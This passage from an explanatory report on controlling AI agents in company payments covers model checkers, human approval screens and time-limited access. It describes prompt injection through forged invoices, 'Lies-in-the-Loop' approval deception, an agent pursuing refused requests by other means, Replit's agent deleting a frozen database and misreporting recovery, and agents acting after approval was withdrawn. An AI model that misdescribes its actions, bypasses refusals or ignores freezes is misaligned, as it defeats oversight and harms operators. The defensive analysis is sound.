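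A vote among several models suffers from the same overlap. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges *n* correlated ones are worth as

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)*

By this formula, their three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3 per cent of the time, barely better than the 92 per cent average for a single model. In a separate test, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 per cent of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

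Hard cases could make any two models err together. Hossain and colleagues controlled for difficulty, which they measured by the error rates of a group of smaller models, and the correlation among leading models on the 400 cases hardly changed. They don't claim to know what causes the correlation.

The correlation was much lower, at 0.07, between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run. But the small models erred in about 34 per cent of cases. By the same kind of calculation, a small model used as a checker would miss about 45 per cent of a leading model's errors and object to about a third of its correct answers. So many of the objections would be wrong that staff would soon start to ignore them.

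Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested models as reviewers of model-produced work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64, or 42.7 per cent.

The comparison does not clearly show that mixing models improves review. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the model reviewing its own work. The mixed pair still missed 65 planted errors.

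Song's study is a single-author preprint with serious data problems. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output, and Song excluded one run of uncertain origin. A program matched the reviewers' comments to planted errors described in Korean, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors they caught.

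A fresh session alone made little difference in Song's data. Reviewers who had not seen the original conversation scored 28.6 per cent on a combined measure that penalises missed errors and false alarms, against 27.1 per cent for those in the same conversation, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second review in the same session lowered the score to 21.7 per cent, significantly below the fresh-session result. A company that tells its agent to "check again" may therefore gain nothing and receive more false alarms.

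### A manager agent on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small business in which one agent had to approve another's requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an agent called Claudius run a shop in its San Francisco office. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving out discounts and free items.

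The manager refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 per cent of all requests. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the revenue from those sales entirely. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

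An approval rate of 89 per cent alone does not show that the manager was careless, since many of the requests may have been reasonable. The onion contract is clearer evidence of a shared failure. An employee asked Claudius to agree to a January onion purchase at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The second approval added nothing because neither agent knew about the law or looked it up.

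Anthropic says the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots and that both agents ran on the same model. The two could also talk freely, and staff sometimes found they had spent the night discussing "eternal transcendence". Anthropic reports no trial of a manager on a different model, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the shared model and how much from the conversations or the instructions.

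During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The project's human overseers had to step in. A payment system should identify an approver from credentials it can verify, because an agent may be mistaken about who is in charge.

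Fixed procedures worked better than the manager. Anthropic had Claudius use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Anthropic could not isolate the effect of this change because it made several others during the same period, including newer models and better records of what the stock had cost. But the procedure made Claudius consult information it had previously ignored, while the manager mostly gave a second opinion on the same request.

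### Making the checker independent

For approval-agent to act as a second party, the company needs to separate it from invoice-agent in several ways.

| What to separate | Arrangement for approval-agent | Failure if shared |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | It reads the purchase order and delivery record from their original systems | Both agents rely on the same forged invoice |
| Credentials | It has its own key, which invoice-agent cannot use, and cannot enter or release payments | One agent carries out both steps |
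| Administrator | A different person controls its instructions and access | One employee can change both agents to let a payment through |
| Model | It runs on a different model that catches invoice-agent's real errors | Both misread the same kind of invoice |
| Method | Ordinary code makes every comparison that does not need judgement | A persuasive explanation hides a mismatch |

Inputs probably matter most when someone is trying to deceive the company. Two unrelated models that read the same forged invoice will both get the forger's account number, and neither can detect from the document alone that it is false. Relying on invoice-agent's summary is worse, because it may omit the detail that would have raised suspicion. Instructions that mislead one agent can also pass to the next in its output, which the second agent may trust because it came from another agent.

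Shared memory creates a similar problem even without an attacker. Kovrr points out that if one agent records a wrong account number in a common store, others may treat it as fact. Approval-agent should therefore be able to see the source of each piece of information, and should not count invoice-agent's notes as confirmation of invoice-agent's work.

The checker should also reach its own conclusion before it sees the preparer's. Song describes a pilot, from an earlier report that was not peer reviewed, in which reviewers who could see previous conclusions merely confirmed them. That is weak evidence, but hiding invoice-agent's conclusion has little downside. Approval-agent can work out the supplier, amount and account from the original records, and ordinary code can compare its results with the entry.

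To test whether two models share blind spots, a company needs examples of real errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, gave each model a mix of its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers, without revealing which were which. This shows whether a checker is lenient towards all models' mistakes or especially lenient towards its own. A company could run the same test with invoices, using several models to prepare them.

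If invoice-agent errs on 2 per cent of invoices, staff would have to check about 2,500 by hand to find 50 errors. A checker with a 10 per cent miss rate would miss about five of those 50, and one with a 60 per cent miss rate about 30, so even 50 errors would be enough to tell the two apart. Errors that have already been found, for example through supplier complaints, are easier to collect, but they leave out the unnoticed mistakes that a shared blind spot is most likely to produce.

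Ordinary code is a valuable part of the check because its weaknesses differ from a language model's. It can, for example, confirm that nobody has already paid the invoice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect in chains of reasoning. A program can easily catch a missing delivery record by rejecting any payment without one. The policy gate described earlier can run these tests alongside its checks on amounts and account numbers, and its decision on a given payment does not depend on which model proposed it.

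Code cannot judge whether the company needed the goods or whether a supplier's explanation makes sense. A second model or a human reviewer may help with such questions.

The company still has to decide how many parties its agents count as in the payment system. The cautious choice is to count them all as one until tests show otherwise. Given the six conflicts listed earlier, the agents could then perform at most two of the five steps between them, and the other two parties would have to be people. If approval-agent met the conditions above and caught most of invoice-agent's real errors, the company could count it separately and need only one person per payment. Small payments to long-standing suppliers would be a sensible place to start, because a mistake that both agents missed would cost less.

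## Human approval and what it authorises

If the company counts all its agents as one party, at least two people still have to take part in every payment. Even a gate that mostly runs unattended refers some requests to a person, who gives or withholds an approval, a recorded decision by an authorised party that one particular action may run. An approval can be worthless because the wrong person gave it, or because the right person clicked "yes" without reading. An approval that was sound when Martin gave it at ten o'clock can also be out of date by the time the money moves at noon.

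### Who may approve

Coding tools usually ask for permission from the person who gave the agent its task. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, describes a platform where agents run scientific computing jobs and the user has to confirm each submission. If a company used the same approach for payments, Ruth could tell invoice-agent to pay Harlow Print and then approve the payment when the agent asked her. This would let Ruth catch the agent's mistakes, but it would not stop her from making an improper payment herself.

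The history check described earlier prevents this, as long as it covers both the agent and the person named in the agent's token. It also rules out anyone who changed Harlow Print's bank details. Someone who reports to Ruth would pass the check but might find it hard to refuse her, so the company may want to exclude her staff too.

An approver also needs evidence from a source other than the agent. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that coding agents usually write the text of their own approval requests. In an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, an attacker who controls the agent exploits this by having it describe a harmless action while it prepares a different one, or by having it pad the message until the dangerous part scrolls out of view.

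Suppose invoice-agent tells Martin that this is the usual Harlow Print invoice and that it matches the purchase order. If he has no other information, anyone who has deceived the agent has also deceived him, though the history will still list him as a separate party.

The company's rule for approvers could therefore be:

```
A person may approve a payment if she
  has the right to approve that amount,
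  did not ask the agent to make the payment,
  did not perform a step that conflicts with approving it, and
  can open the underlying records without going through the agent.
```

### What the approver needs to see

According to UT Austin lecture slides on authorising agents, "approve deployment" is too vague a request, and the approver should see the targets, values, timing and preconditions of the exact action. For a payment, Martin's screen could show the following.

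| What Martin sees | Where it comes from | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, account number and amount | The request that will run | An agent that misdescribes the payment |
| Purchase order and delivery record | The purchasing and warehouse systems | An invoice for goods nobody ordered |
| Last change to the bank details, and who made it | The supplier database | A forged account number |
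| The agent, and the person it acts for | The agent's token | Somebody approving her own request |
| The agent's explanation, marked as unverified | The agent | Little by itself |

Weng proposes that a trusted program outside the agent build this screen from the real action and show it over a channel the agent cannot write to. Some banking systems and hardware wallets (devices that hold cryptographic keys) already have such a trusted display.

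Weng's prototype shows how hard this is for general computer commands. It let through, without a warning, 10.0 per cent of the 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary tools on a public list. It also marked 87.0 per cent of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, so a person would have to decide on most routine work. Trusting more tools would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through.

Weng did not build the protected channel or the barrier that would force every action through the program, and did not test the design on people or live agents. The case for the design therefore rests more on argument than measurement. Payments should be easier to display, because an approver can understand "pay $3,200 to the account ending 4417" without decoding it.

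An accurate description of one action can still leave out what the whole sequence does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

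One study compared four screens to find out what helps people review an agent's requests. Each of the 80 volunteers used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
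| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Spelling out the combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the study was too small to be sure. The 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

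Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half the requests they saw were unsafe. An approver who sees one forged invoice a month will probably be less alert. For Martin, the equivalent of the last screen would be a sentence such as "This account number came from an email on 2 October, and nobody has confirmed it with the supplier."

### Why silence should count as refusal

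*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests three levels of approval. Low-risk, reversible actions run immediately. Medium-risk actions run after the user has been notified and given perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for an explicit decision.

The cancellation window is reasonable for saving a draft email but not for a payment, which would go through if Martin was at lunch and missed the request. His silence doesn't show that he read it. A forger who knows the office could exploit this by sending the invoice on a Friday evening or having a compromised agent flood the queue.

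The two errors also have different costs. If Martin fails to recognise a genuine request, the supplier gets the money a day late and may charge a fee, but if he fails to spot a forged one, the company may never recover the money.

An agent can keep working while it waits for approval, even if silence counts as refusal. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that needs approval receives a reference number and can work on other tasks until the answer arrives. If Martin doesn't reply by the deadline, the system can pass the request to another eligible approver.

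The company should also monitor what the agent does after a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by other means. An agent that can keep rephrasing its request may eventually find an approver who is tired or in a hurry, so each new request should show the earlier refusals.

### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

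A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97, and Anthropic accepts that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A better test is to show reviewers requests they should refuse and see whether they refuse them.

Anthropic tested how often people block dangerous commands when asked to approve them, according to the software blog Hyrax. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that judges commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

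Anthropic used results like these to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Weng cites an independent test in which the classifier missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the limits of the task were unclear. However accurate it is, the classifier is a model checking another model, so it cannot give the second person's approval when a payment requires one.

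Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans but click through prompts. Some may reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently. Still, the gap suggests that Martin would review more carefully if the company asked him once about a whole payment rather than about each database entry. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 agent systems and found that most ask about single commands or calls.

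Other studies have found that people approve much of what they should refuse. In a randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the group that relied on human review approved 40.3 per cent of the prompts they saw for actions that went beyond the agent's task. Participants who had written their own permission rules approved 66.8 per cent, but they saw only the actions that their rules had referred to them, so the figures don't show that writing rules made them careless.

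*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers on public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months.

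Some of the extra trust may have been deserved because the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out, since they did not measure code quality directly. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits declining attention better than growing confidence alone. A company should not treat a long run of approvals as evidence that an agent needs less supervision.

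Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the action's effect clear, with a few reports in both groups.

### Four hundred requests a day

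Suppose agents send Martin 400 requests a day. The table shows how long he would need to handle them, based on two of the times from the study of approval screens.

| Time per request | Kind of review | Time for 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3 seconds | Median with a short description | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 30 seconds | A quick look | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 33.2 seconds | Median with the combined effect spelled out | 3 hours 41 minutes |
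| 3 minutes | Opening the purchase order and delivery record | 20 hours |

The company would need three full-time approvers to spend three minutes on each request. Martin could finish before lunch if he spent 30 seconds on each, but he would have little time to open any other record. The company has to either pay for the longer review or send him fewer requests.

A value threshold is the simplest way to cut the number of payments Martin reviews. If 320 of the 400 payments are for less than $1,000 and he reviews only the other 80, he needs four hours at three minutes each. The 320 unreviewed payments could still add up to almost $320,000 a day, so the company also needs a cap on their daily total. Martin should also review any payment to a recently changed account, whatever the amount, as in the gate's rule for releasing payments.

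Sampling means reviewing a random share of the payments below the threshold. The chance of catching at least one of *n* forged invoices is

*1 − (1 − share reviewed × share of forgeries the reviewer refuses)ⁿ*

If Martin reviews 10 per cent of invoices and refuses 75.8 per cent of the forgeries he sees, as people did with the best screen, he has a 7.6 per cent chance of catching a single forged invoice. If the forger sends 20, Martin has a 79 per cent chance of catching at least one. With the 13.6 per cent refusal rate from Anthropic's test, his chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls to 24 per cent. Sampling can uncover a repeated fraud or a faulty agent, but it offers little protection against one large theft.

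The company could also approve reversible steps automatically. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Some actions are always forbidden, some run automatically, and a person decides the rest. *PegasusAI Studio*'s agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because such a change could alter the agents' own permissions.

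An easily reversed step in a payment process can have irreversible consequences. After a change of bank details, a clerk can restore the old account number in seconds, but she can't retrieve money already sent to the new account. The company should therefore classify each step by what later steps will do with the result. For example, creating a draft invoice is safe to automate if nothing can pay it without approval.

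Thresholds and sampling work best after ordinary code has rejected the obvious mismatches. Martin then sees fewer requests and can spend his time on those that need judgement.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. Rotation has a drawback for payments, because a budget holder knows whether anyone ordered the goods and a stand-in may not. The company can also plant a few forged requests that cannot lead to a real payment, and count how many each approver refuses.

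### How an approval fails after Martin gives it

Suppose Martin reads a request carefully and approves a payment of $3,200 to Harlow Print. The payment can still go wrong in three ways.

| Stage | Altered action | Approval used twice | Outdated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Pay the account ending 4417 | Pay the account ending 4417 | Pay "the account on file", which ends 4417 |
| After Martin approves | The agent changes the account to 9902 | The bank pays, but its confirmation gets lost | A deceived clerk changes the file to 9902 |
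| Execution | The system finds an approval for the invoice and pays 9902 | The agent asks again, and the system pays again | The system runs the unchanged request and pays 9902 |

The altered action succeeds because the system checks only that the invoice has an approval. *Agent-First Tool API* avoids this by storing the complete request when the agent asks for approval, then running that stored copy. A system can also compare fingerprints of the approved and final requests. This kind of check raised Jing's blocking rate for altered and misused approvals.

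Real products have had similar faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for faults in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had not covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. In one Cursor case, the user approved a command that had hidden arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common these faults are.

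One approval can lead to two payments even if every token works only once. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent approved to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the agent never receives the confirmation, so it asks again. The system correctly rejects the old token, then issues a new one based on the same approval.

Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families an uncertain result after a high-risk action to test how often they would repeat it. The agents proposed an equivalent action in 4,036 of 10,152 runs (39.8 per cent). The rate was 58.0 per cent after a lost confirmation and 46.0 per cent after a timeout. These figures apply only when something has already gone wrong, but payment systems do lose confirmations, even without any forgery.

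The outdated approval is harder to catch because nobody has altered the request. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent" and proposes a trial run that shows the effect of a risky action before it happens. Checking the request against a stored copy or fingerprint would not detect the problem, since the words "the account on file" are the same before and after the clerk's change. In the other five of Santos-Grueiro's advisories, an approval still applied after a change of this kind, such as a rewritten script.

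### Checking the approval again at execution

The remedy is to record exactly what Martin approved and check it when the payment runs. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. The approval record might look like this:

```json
{
  "approval": "AP-0716",
  "request_hash": "b21f...",
  "approver": "martin",
  "amount": 3200,
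  "account_ending": "4417",
  "supplier_record_version": 7,
  "expires": "2026-10-07T17:00:00Z",
  "status": "unused"
}
```

The system uses the record as follows:

When an agent asks for approval, the system should replace phrases such as "the account on file" with actual values, then store the request and calculate its hash. It should show the stored request to an eligible approver. If the approver says yes before the deadline, the system should save the approval record. Otherwise, it should refuse the request.

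When the payment is about to run:
5. Calculate the hash of the request that will run.
6. Find one approval with the same hash, approver and amount
   that is unused, unexpired and not withdrawn.
7. Check that the approver is still eligible and that the
   supplier's account and the purchase order have not changed.
8. If any check fails, refuse.
9. Mark the approval "in progress" and give it a payment reference.
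10. Send the payment to the bank with that reference.
11. When the bank confirms, mark the approval "used".
```

Like the history check, steps 5 to 9 have to run as one indivisible operation. The same method works whether somebody is approving a payment or extra access for an agent.

Steps 9 to 11 follow the design of CapLease, a system that Xu and colleagues built. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the payment system resends the request with the same reference, and the bank returns the earlier result without paying twice. CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests, including 12,000 runs in which the researchers killed and restarted the software. When they used a receiving system that ignored the reference, duplicates occurred. A company should therefore confirm that its bank recognises repeated references.

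Step 6 specifies "one approval" to prevent a system from combining parts of different approvals. Suppose Martin approves the payment while Harlow Print's account ends in 4417. The account changes to 9902, and he approves that too, but later withdraws the second approval. A careless system might check separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval matches the current account. The first approval would pass one test and the second would pass the other, even though nobody currently approves a payment to 9902. Santos-Grueiro calls this pooling, and requires a single approval to pass every test. The problem appeared only in cases constructed for the study, not in the advisories.

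### Testing agents whose approval changes

Santos-Grueiro calls the check at execution "commit-time authorization" and tested what happens without it. Agents running on five models carried out 18 tasks ending in a lasting change to a record. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent was given no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agent finished the task with an unauthorised change.

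| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some runs. In many of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so those failures are weak evidence of its judgement. Its use of the status tool is better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. A company that relies on the agent to check whether Martin's approval still stands is therefore relying on behaviour that varies between models.

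Even an agent that checks its authority can act without it if that authority is lost between the check and the action. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has an approval feature that runs an approved action without checking again. In paired tests, it applied all 28 changes that were no longer authorised by the time they ran, while a version with an extra check refused all 28. The systems with the extra check got perfect scores partly because the test judged them by the same rule they enforced. The more useful finding is that they didn't block authorised changes.

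Ordinary performance tests can miss an agent that acts after approval has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval late in three tasks from a customer-service benchmark, and four of the models made the unauthorised change in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark gave every run full marks because it checked only the final database. A company that tests its agent by counting correctly paid invoices would likewise miss payments made without valid approval.

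The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Unnecessary refusals are a bigger problem. When 16 agents tried to update the same record under approvals tied to one version of it, the first update changed the version and the system refused the other 15. Tying each approval only to the relevant facts reduces these refusals. For example, a new account number should cancel Martin's approval, but a new postal address probably should not.

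The check also depends on accurate labels for what each tool does. When Xu and colleagues labelled tools that change data as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action. Whoever writes the labels can therefore control which actions Martin sees.

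## Giving agents elevated access for a limited time

Just-in-time access gives an agent an elevation, a temporary increase in what it may do, for one task. Martin's approval of the Harlow Print payment expires at five o'clock, but without just-in-time access, the bank credential the agent uses to make the payment may work for years. If somebody misleads the agent at midnight, it can still use that credential to access the account.

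Many accounts hold far more access than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several cloud services in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. The paper also describes a coding agent that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with an older type of access token. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach. In an attack reported in 2025, a malicious instruction in a public project led such an agent to read its user's private projects and publish what it found.

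### Replit's production database

Standing access can do damage even without an attacker. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He reported that the agent had deleted his production database, the live copy an application depends on, after he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data.

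Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. The agent still had write access to the live database, so nothing outside the model enforced the freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. The separation matters more than the planning mode because it removes access the agent did not need while experimenting.

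A time limit alone might not have saved Lemkin's data, because the agent deleted the database while it was working, when a temporary right to change it could well have been active. A payments team needs a separate test environment as well as time limits. Its agents can try things out on a test ledger with no connection to the bank, and receive access to the real account only for a payment run.

### One payment run, step by step

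Suppose the company has a separate agent, payment-agent, that releases approved payments for Priya, the treasurer. The agent normally has no access to the bank. On the afternoon of 7 October, it has three payments to release and gets elevated access as follows.

1. The agent proves its identity with a key of its own.
2. It requests one right, to release payments, for one stated task, today's payment run.
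3. A policy program looks up the run in the company's records. It checks that each payment has a valid approval and that neither the agent nor Priya has performed a conflicting step. It then allows the request, refuses it or refers it to a person.
4. If the answer is yes, the program issues a lease, a record of what the agent may do and until when.
5. The agent sends each payment to a broker, a program that can use the bank credential in the vault. The broker checks the payment against the lease, adds the credential and passes the payment to the bank. It returns only the result to the agent.
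6. The lease ends after three minutes, or sooner if the agent finishes and gives it up. The broker then refuses further payments.

The lease might contain this:

```json
{
  "lease": "L-2041",
  "agent": "payment-agent",
  "acting_for": "priya",
  "task": "payment-run-2026-10-07",
  "right": "release_payment",
  "approvals": ["AP-0716", "AP-0717", "AP-0719"],
  "max_payments": 3,
  "max_total": 9850,
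  "starts": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T14:03:00Z"
}
```

The broker can be the same program as the executor behind the policy gate. Like the executor, it keeps the bank credential out of the model's context (the text the model works from), so the agent cannot repeat the credential in an email, write it to a log or give it to a forger who asks for it.

The agent can still misuse the bank account through the broker while the lease is open, so the broker has to check every payment, not just the first. In one scenario in guidance led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that initial authorization. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can use sensitive account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a fresh cryptographic proof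 of identity before every privileged call and a central policy check on every request.

A broker is also an attractive target for attackers, since it can use credentials for many systems. Like the policy gate, it controls only the access that goes through it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa say the most demanding assumption in their design is that no access bypasses these controls, because a tool may have a built-in password or keep a token from an earlier job.

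### The first credential

To request a lease, the agent must already have a way to prove who it is. Engineers call this the "secret zero" problem. If a company moves every password into a vault but stores the vault's password in a configuration file, anyone who finds that password can get all the others.

One solution is for the platform that starts the agent to confirm its identity. When the company's server launches payment-agent, a trusted program on that server checks which software is running and requests a certificate from the company's identity service. The certificate is a signed statement that links the agent's name to a cryptographic key. The agent's private key is created on the server, so nobody has to type it in or send it anywhere. The certificate expires after perhaps an hour, and the server obtains a new one if the agent is still running. SPIFFE, the identity framework that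 NIST's project may use, supports this approach.

This first credential should let the agent request leases and do nothing else. A thief who copies both the certificate and the private key can also request leases until the certificate expires. The company limits the damage mainly through the policy program, which refuses any request that doesn't match an approved payment run. A request that does match one lets the thief make only the payments Martin has already approved.

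The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies also recommend giving each agent its own keys and an entry in a trusted register. Systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the register, and staff should regularly compare the register with the agents actually running. The agencies want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

That last proof helps against someone who replaces the agent's software, but it does not detect prompt injection, because an agent that treats a forged invoice as genuine is still running the correct code.

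### Ten hours a year

The time saved is easy to calculate. A standing right is open for 8,760 hours a year. If the company makes 200 payment runs a year and each needs three minutes, the agent needs the right for

*200 × 3 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours*

The agent can make payments for only 0.11 per cent of the year, so somebody who steals its access at a random moment will almost always be unable to pay anyone.

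A time limit on elevated access gives little protection against a forged invoice with instructions in its small print, unless the company separates the payment session from the mailbox, as it might under Meta's Rule of Two. The agent reads the invoice in the course of its work, and the instructions either take effect then or stay in its context until the payment run begins.

Three minutes is also a long time for software. At two calls a second, the agent can make

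*2 × 180 = 360 calls*

in a single window. A clerk with the same three minutes might manage two or three payments. The lease therefore needs limits on the number and value of payments. The table assumes that the broker never allows a single payment above $5,000.

| What the lease limits | Most that a misled agent could pay out |
|---|---|
| Time only | $1,800,000 (360 payments of $5,000) |
| Time, and three payments | $15,000 |
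| Time, three payments, and a total of $9,850 | $9,850 |
| The three approved payments only | $9,850, all to the approved accounts |

The option in the last row is the safest because the agent can no longer choose the payee. It still fails if the approved account number was false, so Martin has to see when the bank details last changed.

Simultaneous requests and lost confirmations can cause errors in a count limit, just as they do in running totals and single-use approvals, so the broker needs the same safeguards. The company also has to limit the number of leases, because an agent that can renew its three-minute lease at any time effectively has standing access. Since there is about one run per working day, a second request on the same day could go to Priya.

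Cancelling a lease early also involves a delay. If a system keeps accepting a cancelled credential for another 30 seconds, the agent can make 60 more calls at the same rate. Routing every payment through the broker helps, because the broker can refuse it immediately, even if the bank has not yet processed the cancellation.

A lease can also be too short. If the bank responds slowly and the lease expires after two of the three payments, the agent should request a new lease for only the third. If the company instead extends every lease to an hour, its yearly total of elevated access rises from 10 hours to 200.

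### Charging an agent for access

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose giving each agent a budget for access, on top of a time limit. The agent starts with a small set of rights at no charge and pays for anything beyond it by the minute. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

*cost per minute = proximity factor × total weight of the extra rights*

A right to read has a weight of 1, a right to write 3 and a right to administer 9. The proximity factor rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It is 1.5 when the session has one of those properties and 3 when it has two. Reading and writing one project in a session with two of the properties therefore uses 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units of the agent's budget a minute. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third property, whatever the agent's budget.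 More powerful rights also have shorter leases, at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

In the paper's example, an agent has to repair some code. It buys read access, diagnoses the problem, buys write access for six minutes, and then gives up both. This costs 93 units, while buying both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. The budget therefore rewards an agent for waiting to request access until it needs it and giving it up promptly, provided that the price affects the model's behavior.

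In another illustration, a malicious instruction makes the agent collect read access to private projects, one a minute. The agent gets access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and it keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes. The rule on combinations then stops it from publishing their contents. This rule still applies after the read access expires, because the agent may still have the private text in its context.

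These figures come from a simulation with settings chosen to show how the scheme works, not from a test on real agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa also acknowledge that a budget limits exposure but not harm, since an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. An agent can make a payment just as quickly. For moving money, a list of approved payments gives firmer protection than a budget, which seems better suited to agents whose work nobody can list in advance.

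### Working out which rights a task needs

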